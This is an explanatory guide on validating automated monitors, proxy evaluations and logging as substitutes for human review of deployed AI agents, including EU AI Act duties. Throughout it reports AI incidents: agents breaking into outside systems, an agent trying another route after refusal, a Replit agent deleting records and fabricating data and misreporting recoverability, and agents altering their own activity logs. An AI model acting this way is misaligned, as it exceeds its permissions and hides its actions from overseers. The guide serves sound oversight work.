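# Substitutes for direct human review of deployed AI systems: choosing them, validating them and judging them after a failure

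## Direct human review and the reasons it cannot always be done

In direct human review, a person reads or watches what an AI system did and judges it. Companies use it to find out whether a deployed system, one already in use by customers or staff, behaves as they intended. Each review covers a session, which is one continuous run or conversation. The reviewer normally works from a transcript, the stored record of the session's inputs, outputs and tool calls (the model's requests to other software, such as to run a command or send an email). Some transcripts also include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

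A reviewer has to know the target failure, which is the specific kind of bad behaviour or fault that the review should find. An example is an agent (an AI model that acts through tools over many steps) deleting a customer's files without permission. A substitute is any method that replaces direct human review for a stated kind of failure. The kind must be stated because a method that reliably finds deleted files may be useless for finding bad medical advice.

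Substitutes come in three kinds. The first is an automated monitor, which is a rule, a classifier or an AI model that examines records of deployed behaviour and flags suspected failures. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This monitor guards the company's testing environments by checking whether a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly obtains internet access. If so, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

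A proxy evaluation is a test or indirect measure whose result people take as evidence of how the system behaves in deployment. After four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a simulation of one incident and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Nobody has observed the newer models in the real situation, so the 30% figure has to be used in place of that observation. Anthropic is cautious about the figure because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

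Instrumentation means sensors and logging that record what the system does. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Full logging there would cover every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with another agent. A log entry alone can sometimes settle a question, such as whether the agent opened the account before the identity check. More often a person or a monitor has to assess the log, and a fault in the logging then prevents that review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off the blocking of dangerous content on platforms for outside contractors. Because the setting also turned off logging, flagged traffic never reached any reviewer.

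### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, catalogues the difficulties of monitoring deployed systems. The team began with 23 papers and a draft list of monitoring categories, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and expanded the literature review to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but the attendances it lists (33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger consortium meeting) add up to 216.

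The sorting produced six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether it maintains consistent service across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether its outputs are of high quality and people can understand it
- security: where it is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and guidelines
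- large-scale impacts: what wide downstream effects it has, including on human flourishing

Rao and colleagues divide the difficulties into gaps (areas that lack attention), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions, and they admit that these categories overlap. For example, the full document lists detecting deceptive behaviour as a barrier, while NIST's March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, lists it as a gap.

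Two of the barriers bear directly on human review. The first is the difficulty of scaling human-driven monitoring while a company rapidly adds users. The second is a lack of ground truth, meaning real cases labeled with the right answer. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that found such labels after deployment "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The two barriers make each other worse, because ground truth usually comes from a person reading the case. A company that can have people read only a few cases therefore also has few labels for scoring an automated monitor. How to balance automated and human-validated monitoring remains an open question.

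The catalogue records what practitioners said, based on notes the hosts took by hand, and its literature search stopped in June 2025. It shows that people in the field run into these obstacles, but judging how large the obstacles are requires figures from particular companies and investigations.

### Why people cannot read everything

Five obstacles can prevent direct review, and more money would remove only some of them. Hiring more reviewers would help when there is too much to read, but not when a contract forbids reading or the log is on another firm's server.

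**Volume.** In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected published figures on the agents that AI companies run internally. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. Because the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues infer that the agents produce 50 to 100 million a week and that people read at most one in a million. By their reading of OpenAI's reports, between 0.001% and 0.01% of that company's internal coding runs went forward for review. The weekly total is inferred, so these figures show only an order of magnitude, and they may not apply to customer traffic because they cover internal use.

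Reviewers have the most options when volume is the only obstacle, because they can still read any single session. They can read a random sample, or have software scan everything and then read what it flags. The software usually works in stages, starting with a filter that uses little compute and following it with one that uses more. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents like the four it had found, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. (OpenAI's look-back in 2026 covered 50 petabytes of records.) The weakness of filtering in stages is that later stages cannot recover what an earlier one drops. Anthropic's first search in July, over some 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set.

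**Speed.** A review can be accurate and still come too late. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues recount, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run did not end until 2.5 hours after that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the general point that if an agent keeps working while a question waits for a human, the human may say no only after the effects have occurred.

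The transcript survives, so people can still learn from the failure afterwards, but they lose the chance to prevent it. Prevention then requires either an automatic block or a checkpoint where the agent must wait for approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checkpoints only where intervention can still change the outcome. Waiting can take up a lot of time. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that around 80% of Claude sessions at the company consists of idle waiting for human input. This may help explain why the software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time and mostly checked the final output. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review alone does not reliably catch agents' errors.

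**Length and technical difficulty.** Some single sessions are too long or too technical for a reviewer. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined one run in which an agent tried to produce a machine-learning paper. It made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents (helpers that did parts of the work) and generated about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 89% of them from the sub-agents. Large investigations can also take longer than planned. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, planned two days on site to review an OpenAI incident and needed six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

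Sampling fewer sessions does not help when a single session is too long to read in full. The reviewer then needs a way to find the relevant passages. The Transect software has AI models label the phases of a run and links each label to the matching part of the transcript, so that an expert can read those passages and skip others. The labels can be wrong. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement among several AI judges does not establish that they are correct, and that their judgements must be compared with ground truth, usually an expert's validated judgement. Experts are also scarce, and their work can require both time and knowledge of the field, as in Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, where a reviewer must judge whether an agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

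**Privacy and contract terms.** Sometimes a transcript exists and a competent reviewer is available, but no one is allowed to read it. According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and commitments to business customers can also block sharing. Where the terms allow software to process the content, an automated monitor can still report totals or alerts without showing anyone the text. Under zero data retention, where the provider keeps no copy, the monitor has to process the content as it passes through. Proxy evaluations on invented inputs also remain possible. The harder problem is that no one can check whether the monitor was right to flag a session if no one may read it.

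**Records held by several parties.** A customer's agent may call one company's model, another's database and a third's payment service. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that the bank's data would lie with different actors who don't share it, so even a bank willing to pay for full logging could not assemble a complete record. Automated monitors face the same obstacle as human reviewers, since neither can examine records that someone else holds. Each party can log what crosses the boundary it controls, but seeing beyond that requires an agreement to share records. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for agent records that would cover which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy protections designed in from the start.

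### A worked example and five measures

In a hypothetical deployment, a company runs an agent that works in its customers' accounts. The agent completes 1,000,000 sessions a month. In 100 of them it changes or deletes data without permission, which is the target failure. The company doesn't know how many of these failures occur, and its reviewers can read 2,000 sessions a month.

If the reviewers pick the 2,000 sessions at random, each has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of being harmless. The chance that all 2,000 are harmless is 0.9999 to the power of 2,000, or about 82%, so the reviewers have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure. On average they would find one every five months. They would also learn very little from a month without a finding, because halving the number of failures from 100 a month to 50 would only raise the chance of a clean sample from 82% to about 90%.

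Now suppose the company adds an automated monitor that examines every session. It flags 80 of the 100 failures, but also 1,000 harmless sessions. Five measures describe the situation.

| Measure | Plain meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all sessions that contain the target failure | 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01% |
| Coverage | Share of sessions that the method examines at all | 100% for the monitor, 0.2% for the reviewers' random sample |
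| Recall | Share of true failures that the method flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless sessions that the method flags | 1,000 of 999,900, or about 0.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged sessions that contain a true failure | 80 of 1,080, or about 7% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. More than nine flags in ten are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 0.1%, because harmless sessions outnumber failures by about ten thousand to one. The monitor still helps the reviewers. They have time to review all 1,080 flagged sessions, which include 80 failures, whereas a random sample of 2,000 sessions would contain 0.2 failures on average. If the false-alarm rate were 0.3%, the monitor would flag about 3,080 sessions, more than the reviewers could handle.

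Coverage limits recall. If the monitor examined only 60% of sessions and the failures were spread evenly, the same monitor would catch 48 failures and miss 52. Real monitors have such limits. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's coverage figure applies to its "most-used internal platform" and that OpenAI reports monitoring in "most" deployment settings.

### Human judgement as a reference

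The example assumes that the 100 failures are known. In practice, somebody has to decide which sessions count as failures. The company usually scores the monitor against reference labels, which are judgements made by trained people. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) points out that people can interpret context and recognise subtle breaches of policy, which makes them well suited to this role. But they also make mistakes and overturn one another's judgements.

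Appeals against account bans give a rough measure of how often a second review changes a first decision. From January to June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. This rate is an imperfect measure of disagreement between human reviewers, because software may have made some of the first decisions and people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Anthropic's review of its own incident transcripts is a more direct example, though only one. In July the company described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude believed it was attacking a simulation. After a longer analysis of the same transcripts, it withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly.

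Developers have tested their monitors far more than their human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test that plants artificial failures to see how many the reviewers catch, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. So a recall of 80% against human labels means only that the monitor flagged 80% of what the reviewers called failures. If the reviewers overlooked one kind of failure, a monitor that missed only that kind would still score 100%.

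## Deciding whether a substitute is acceptable

A company can judge a proposed substitute by asking six questions about one target failure at a time. The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody can measure how many failures a monitor catches until people agree on what counts as a failure. If an answer is "no", the company must usually keep people reading some sessions, deploy the system more narrowly, or use software to block certain actions before they happen. Occasionally, it should not deploy the system at all.

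### Six questions

**1. Would two people agree on what counts as the failure?** The company can find out by giving two reviewers the same sessions. Suppose each marks 20 of 100 sessions as failures, but only 10 appear on both lists. A monitor that copied the first reviewer perfectly would have a recall of 50% when scored against the second. Disagreement often starts with unclear instructions. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that many organisations deploy agents without specifying what the agents may do, so they monitor them against an unwritten idea of good behaviour.

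If reviewers disagree, the company should limit the agent to tasks that a clear rule can cover, such as "delete a record only after the customer has confirmed that deletion". People should keep reviewing the unclear cases, because their disagreements show where the rule needs improving.

**2. Does the failure leave a trace in the records?** An agent's own account of its work is a poor record. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) recounts how a Replit coding agent deleted 1,206 executives' records, invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage and wrongly told the user that the data was unrecoverable. Activity logs are better if the agent can't edit them. The Indian Express reported that, after a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents, investigators found that about 20% of the participating agents had tried to alter their activity logs.

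Logging only a sample of sessions to save money can also remove the trace of a failure. Srikumar and Nguyen note that network security teams may log one data packet in every 1,000. This can be enough to follow general traffic, but if the company in the worked example logged one session in 1,000, it would record on average one failure every ten months, although 100 occur each month.

Partial human review does not help here, because the reviewers depend on the same records. The company has to add logging or remove the tools whose use it can't log. If it can do neither and the failure would be serious, it should not deploy the system.

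**3. Can anyone measure recall?** To measure recall, the company needs either seeded failures, which are artificial examples put through the monitoring pipeline, or a search of the sessions that the monitor passed. Reading only the flagged sessions is not enough. In the worked example, reviewers find 80 true failures among 1,080 flags, and they would find the same 80 whether the real total were 100 (a recall of 80%) or 1,000 (a recall of 8%).

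If neither is practical, the monitor can still find failures, but a lack of flags is not evidence that failures are rare, so people need to keep reading a random sample. If a failure is too rare for a sample to find and too harmful to tolerate, the company should block the action that causes it.

**4. Does a warning arrive before the harm becomes irreversible?** Detection lag is the time between a failure and the moment someone who can act learns of it. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The company must also count the time it takes to stop the system. Huang describes a Meta researcher who sent several stop commands from her phone while an agent mass-deleted her email. The agent continued until she terminated the process manually.

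Sometimes a company can give itself more time, for instance by keeping deleted files recoverable for 30 days. It can't do this for leaked data, which others may copy at once. If a warning would come too late, something has to check the action before it happens. METR has described a monitor that does this: an AI system examines each action an agent proposes and pauses the run for human review if the action looks harmful. The Indian Express reports that METR also listed ways the monitor could fail. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor or evade detection, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it.

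Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is needed for failures nobody predicted, because restrictions, such as running agents in a sealed environment, assume the designers can predict the failures. This is a good reason to keep monitoring alongside a block, although some engineers would rather rely on restrictions alone. It doesn't make a late warning any more useful.

**5. Does the substitute have different blind spots from the system it watches?** Suppose the same model powers both the agent and the monitor, and both wrongly treat any folder named "old" as one the customer no longer needs. If this error causes 30 of the 100 monthly failures, the monitor misses all 30. With 80% recall on the other 70, it catches 56 of the 100. A test whose seeded failures included no such folders would still measure recall at 80%.

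Changing the model may help, but two models can share a mistake. It is more reliable to add a method that works differently, such as a fixed rule that counts deletions in the log. If the company can't find one, people should examine some of the sessions that the monitor passed, especially those where the monitor and the agent had to make the same difficult judgement. If an action could cause severe harm, the company should block it with a rule that doesn't depend on either model's judgement.

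**6. Can a person still examine what the monitor flags?** Privacy terms may forbid it, or there may be too many flags. Srikumar and Nguyen describe security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and cite a figure of 71% for burnout among such staff. If there are too many flags, the company can deploy to fewer customers until its reviewers can keep up. If privacy terms forbid review, it can ask customers to let people read only the flagged sessions. If they refuse, it can let the monitor block actions automatically, but only where a mistaken block does little damage and the customer can challenge it.

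### Three cases

The answers differ greatly between failures, even within one product.

| Question | Forbidden text in a single answer | Misuse spread over many accounts | Agent exceeding its authority in ordinary-looking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would two people agree? | Usually, given a written policy | Only if they examine the accounts together | Only if someone has written down the agent's authority |
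| Is there a trace? | Yes, in the answer | Only if the company can link accounts | Yes, if the log is complete and the agent can't edit it |
| Can anyone measure recall? | Yes, with seeded examples | Poorly, as complete known cases are scarce | Partly, with seeded sequences of steps |
| Is the warning in time? | Yes, if the check precedes delivery | Sometimes, as evidence accumulates slowly | Often not, for deletions and leaks |
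| Are the blind spots different? | Only testing can show this | No, if the monitor examines single sessions | No, if the monitor judges single steps |
| Can a person examine the flags? | Yes, unless privacy terms forbid it | Yes, with access to all the accounts | Yes, with time and expertise |
| Reasonable choice | Automatic block, possibly without routine human reading | Monitor groups of accounts and limit each account | Block irreversible steps and review whole runs |

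When an AI system gives forbidden text in a single answer, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, the whole failure is in that answer, so software can check it before the user receives it. Cost used to be an obstacle. Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations once added 23% to computing costs, but Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company cut this to about 1% by filtering traffic in stages. This case is the best candidate for a substitute, as long as users can't get the same instructions by splitting their request into harmless-looking parts.

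Spreading those parts over many accounts makes detection much harder. Suppose a fraud ring uses 500 accounts, each for one session that produces an ordinary business letter. Reviewers who read 2,000 of a million sessions at random would see one of these letters on average and have no reason to flag it. Reading single sessions more carefully wouldn't help. The company needs software that compares accounts, perhaps by payment details or near-identical wording, and investigators who examine the groups it finds. If privacy terms forbid such comparisons, the company can only limit what each account may do, for example by requiring proof of identity before an account sends messages in bulk.

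Arora describes an agent that exceeded its authority in small steps. OpenAI had asked it to summarise public data on medical spending. When the agent was refused access to the Australian Medicare website by one route, it tried another. Either request might look routine alone, but Arora told The Indian Express that the system should have treated a refusal followed by a different attempt as a warning sign. A monitor can apply that rule only if it examines several steps together.

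Huang interprets the Replit deletion in the same way, as the product of many individually plausible operations that nobody challenged. It is not the best example, because a bulk deletion is hardly an ordinary step and a rule requiring confirmation would probably have stopped it. The wider argument, that a record of 47 approved steps may not show where they lead, is still sound. One remedy Huang discusses is a Google DeepMind proposal to delegate a task only if software can verify its outcome, and to specify the agent's authority for each part of its plan. This would make the failure much easier to define, but it would also rule out much of the open-ended work people use agents for.

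Written limits must also be enforced by something other than the agent. The Meta researcher had told her email agent to suggest deletions and take no action until she approved, but its memory system dropped the instruction.

### Replacement, triage and backstop

A company that gets good answers to the six questions still has to decide how much people will read. Under full replacement, nobody routinely reads sessions to look for the target failure. Under triage, the monitor selects which sessions people read. With a backstop, people read a sample of the sessions that the monitor passed. A company can combine a backstop with triage.

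Replacing human review entirely requires the most evidence. The company needs to measure the monitor's recall, with a margin of error, on cases that resemble real use, and repeat the measurement whenever it changes the agent or the monitor. It then has to decide whether the failures the monitor misses are tolerable. At 80% recall, the worked example leaves 20 unnoticed deletions a month. That may be acceptable if customers can restore their files with one click, and unacceptable if the files are gone for good. If the monitor also stops sessions automatically, its 0.1% false-alarm rate means it interrupts 1,000 harmless sessions a month.

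In triage, people review the monitor's flags, which reduces the damage from false alarms. Triage doesn't catch failures the monitor missed, so the company still needs to know the monitor's recall. It also needs to test its reviewers. If the monitor flags 80% of failures and reviewers correctly identify 90% of those, the combined process catches 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all failures.

A backstop is better at detecting common failures than rare ones. After reading the 1,080 flagged sessions, the reviewers in the worked example have time for 920 more. The monitor has passed 998,920 sessions, including 20 failures, so a random sample of 920 has only about a 2% chance of containing a failure. Even if the monitor stopped catching any failures, the chance that month would be just 9%. If one passed session in 500 contained a failure, the chance would be about 84%. Before relying on a backstop, a company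 should show that its sample is large enough to detect failures at the rate it worries about.

These arrangements can differ between agents. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should decide what to monitor based on risk, rather than on engineering budget as they do now. They contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. The first might need human review of only a small sample, while the second could justify both triage and a substantial backstop.

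### Accepting a substitute that nobody has validated

Companies often lack the evidence described above. They may have an untested monitor and no capacity for human review, and must decide whether to use the monitor anyway.

The argument for using an unvalidated monitor is that a confirmed failure is valuable whatever the monitor's recall. Suppose the monitor in the worked example caught only 10 of the 100 failures and still flagged 1,000 harmless sessions. Reviewers who read the flagged sessions would find 10 failures a month, compared with 0.2 from a random sample of 2,000 sessions. They could fix the causes and use the confirmed cases to improve the monitor. Refusing to use the monitor until someone has validated it would lose these benefits.

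The case against is that people may treat the monitor as proof of safety. Huang similarly criticizes rules that demand oversight without specifying its level: "They guarantee that someone was watching." Such rules leave open whether that person was watching the right thing. False assurance can do damage if it changes what the company deploys. Without a monitor, the company might limit its agent to 100,000 sessions a month, with 10 failures. Reassured by an untested monitor, it might expand to 1,000,000 sessions, with 100 failures. If the monitor's true recall is 20%, 80 failures a month go unnoticed, eight times as many as in the smaller deployment with no monitor.

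The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can get the benefit of running the monitor without treating it as evidence, which is what causes the harm. The company can reasonably add an untested monitor to a deployment it would have been willing to run without one, but it should not use that monitor to justify more customers, more powerful tools or fewer human reviewers. People who call the monitor "better than nothing" are also comparing it only with no review, when the company could often block the worst actions or deploy more narrowly.

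Outsiders may find it hard to check which of these a company has done. According to Huang, the MIT AI Agent Index examined 30 leading agents and found that 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act divides the duties for "high-risk" systems between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A system is high-risk if it is for a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, or if it is one of certain safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I. The agent in the worked example would be high-risk only if it met one of these descriptions. Four of the Act's articles matter most for substitutes.

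*Article 14* (human oversight), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The article does not require them to read every output, and it allows measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. On a plain reading, an automated monitor can be one of the oversight tools. Using it for triage fits well if its alerts go to someone who can stop the system. If the monitor fully replaces routine reading of sessions, a person must still have the information and power to intervene.

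The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, so a monitor can't take their place. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Huang objects that Article 14 never specifies the level at which oversight must work. A company might argue that approving each command is enough, even if nobody considers their combined effect. A regulator could answer that oversight must match the system's autonomy, so oversight of a highly autonomous agent would have to cover its overall results. Article 14 also requires providers to help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the uneven division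 of this responsibility between providers and deployers. Automation bias could also affect triage if reviewers trust the monitor's verdict more than their own reading.

**Article 26 (deployers)** requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the pre-Omnibus wording of the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Software can do the monitoring and store the logs, but the deployer must still assign qualified people to oversee the system.

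**Article 12 (record-keeping)** requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to support the provider's monitoring and to support the deployer's. Logging alone therefore satisfies Article 12 but not the duty of human oversight.

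**Article 72 (post-market monitoring)** requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's text of *Article 72* doesn't require a person to do this, so providers can automate much of it. However, the data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act, and a monitor with unknown recall would be weak support for that evaluation. None of the four articles sets a minimum recall. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

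Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12, 14 and 26 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

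The start date for Article 72 is less clear. The Omnibus postponed only parts of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the Act's general start date as 2 August 2026, so Digital Policy Alert treats the monitoring duty as already applicable to providers of some Annex I systems. But the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the rules on high-risk systems. The postponed chapter contains both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that Article 72 monitoring must check them against. The exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act, including Article 72. Article 72 may therefore be formally in force already, but it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

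## Recording what the system does

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events, but a company still has to choose which events to record and how long to keep the records. Those choices limit every later check, because reviewers and monitors can examine only what the company recorded and kept.

### What each layer reveals

A company can record an agent's work at several points, or layers, from the customer's request to the change in the customer's files.

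| Layer | What the record reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | What the customer asked and what the agent answered | Whether the agent did what its answer claims |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning the model wrote before acting | Any reasoning the model didn't write down |
| Tool calls | Which tool the agent called, with what details and result | What a program did after the agent started it |
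| File and network activity | Which programs ran, which files they changed and which addresses they contacted | Why the agent did it and whether it had permission |
| Account identity | Which login made the request | Which agent acted, if several share a login |
| Effects on outside systems | What changed, such as a deleted file or a completed payment | Which model or session caused the change |

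A model's input includes much more than the customer's message. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that saves everything the model receives before each call, including its standing instructions, stored memories and tool definitions. It also saves the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because a name may not always refer to the same model.

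Storing only a system's outputs makes its failures harder to trace. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined an older collection of 184 failures with output-only logs and judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of them. They then assembled 220 failed runs with full records and had an AI tool look for the step that made each failure inevitable. The tool found the right step in only 30% of cases with the full record, and in 17% without the inputs and the description of the system's set-up. The task is also hard for people. The experts who labeled the steps initially had an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

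A log can show that a system failed without showing where the failure began. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 artificial traces (step-by-step records of a run) in which an agent had to update one particular record, such as an order. In 216 of them, a component chose the wrong record and the mistake took effect several steps later. Five AI models then diagnosed the traces. When the models received only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common open standard for software logs, they detected almost every failure but identified its origin at most 0.5% of the time. With full traces, they identified the origin 34% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because Zhu and Pu planted every mistake in a choice that the reduced format omits, and a company can add its own fields to the standard ones.

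Commercial products differ in what they expose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the survey of 30 agents that Huang cites, used public information. It reported that ten agents gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning, six showed only summarised reasoning, and 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user had reached a usage limit. Developers may keep fuller records, but customers may never get them. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, compared six vendors' trace formats and could recover the agent's action from all of them, but the model's reasoning from none. The formats' overall completeness ranged from 43% to 86%. This is weak evidence, since one person scored one hand-made example per format. None of these studies measured how many events go missing from logs in real use.

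When an agent can run code, a tool-call log may show that the agent started a script but not which files the script changed. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording activity inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files. The software marks the agent's process, then passes the mark to any program it starts, any file those programs write and any program that later reads such a file. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of events missing from the application's own trace. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

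The method wrongly links some programs that exchanged no data, and it does not cover network traffic or the model's intentions. *AgentSight* (2025), an earlier system, also captures network activity and the text sent to and from the model.

Identity is hardest to establish from outside. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents had published stable identifying details that websites could check, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests.

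Inside a company, the problem is telling similar agents apart. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a model fingerprint can't do this because all agents of the same release share it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that internet addresses may not identify a particular agent either, and proposes agent IDs that could link sub-agents to the agent that started them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends a persistent ID for each running agent.

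### From a target failure to a logging plan

To decide what to log, a company can write out the target failure as a series of observable steps. In the worked example, where an agent deletes a customer's file without permission, the steps are:

1. The customer gives an instruction but does not confirm a deletion.
2. The model requests the deletion.
3. The agent's software sends the request to the storage service.
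4. The storage service deletes the file.
5. The file is missing from the customer's account.

The company then checks what writes the record of each step. At least one step needs a record that the agent can't write to. The agent's own software usually logs steps 2 and 3, so a fault in that software could affect both the action and the record. The storage service keeps its own log of step 4, which is independent as long as the agent's login gives it no access to that log. A nightly file list from a separate program would cover step 5.

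This satisfies the rule, but it proves only that the agent deleted a file. Suppose the agent deletes 40,000 files a month, 100 of them without permission. Without a record of the customers' confirmations, investigators couldn't pick out those 100. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. The confirmation screen should therefore save each customer's answer where the agent can't edit it.

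The plan should also name the exact logs and settings. According to Kovrr's *The three questions every AI telemetry claim should survive*, a software vendor's article, Amazon's cloud automatically logs administrative actions but charges extra to log access to individual stored objects. A company might therefore think it has an independent record of deletions when nobody has switched it on. The plan should cover logins too, because if the agent uses the customer's own login, the storage log will attribute its deletions to the customer.

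*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for record-keeping. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool use, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should configure and protect the logs. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

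The logs need protection against changes such as the altered transcripts that METR found in one of the 2026 OpenAI incidents. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection:

- none: anyone with access can change entries without detection
- append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries
- hash-chained: each entry is linked to the one before by a digital fingerprint, so a later change breaks the chain
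- signed: an outsider can verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them

They also report a test of software that checks every tool call before the call runs and produces signed, chained records. The software added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so this delay is a poor reason to leave records unprotected. However, a signature can't show that an entry was correct when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action.

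### Testing whether the records are complete

A company can start by looking for workloads that don't log at all. To find them, it compares the systems that send logs with records kept for other purposes, such as the model provider's bills, the logins it has issued and the servers it rents. If the bill shows 10.3 million model calls in a month and the log contains 10 million, about 3% of calls came from something the log doesn't cover, and the login used for them may identify it.

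Such gaps tend to be in unusual places. OpenAI says less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic is unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local setups, according to IT Brief Australia. In the worked example, 0.1% would be 1,000 sessions a month. If failures were spread evenly, those sessions would contain 0.1 failures on average, but a bespoke setup may have unusual permissions and a higher failure rate. The inventory can also miss some AI use. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that employees may use AI services through personal accounts, which would not appear on a company bill.

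The next test is to send known events through the logging system and count how many arrive. Some loss is a deliberate trade-off. *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, recommends holding log entries in memory and sending them in batches, so the agent never waits for the log server. If the server is unreachable, the agent keeps working but the company loses entries.

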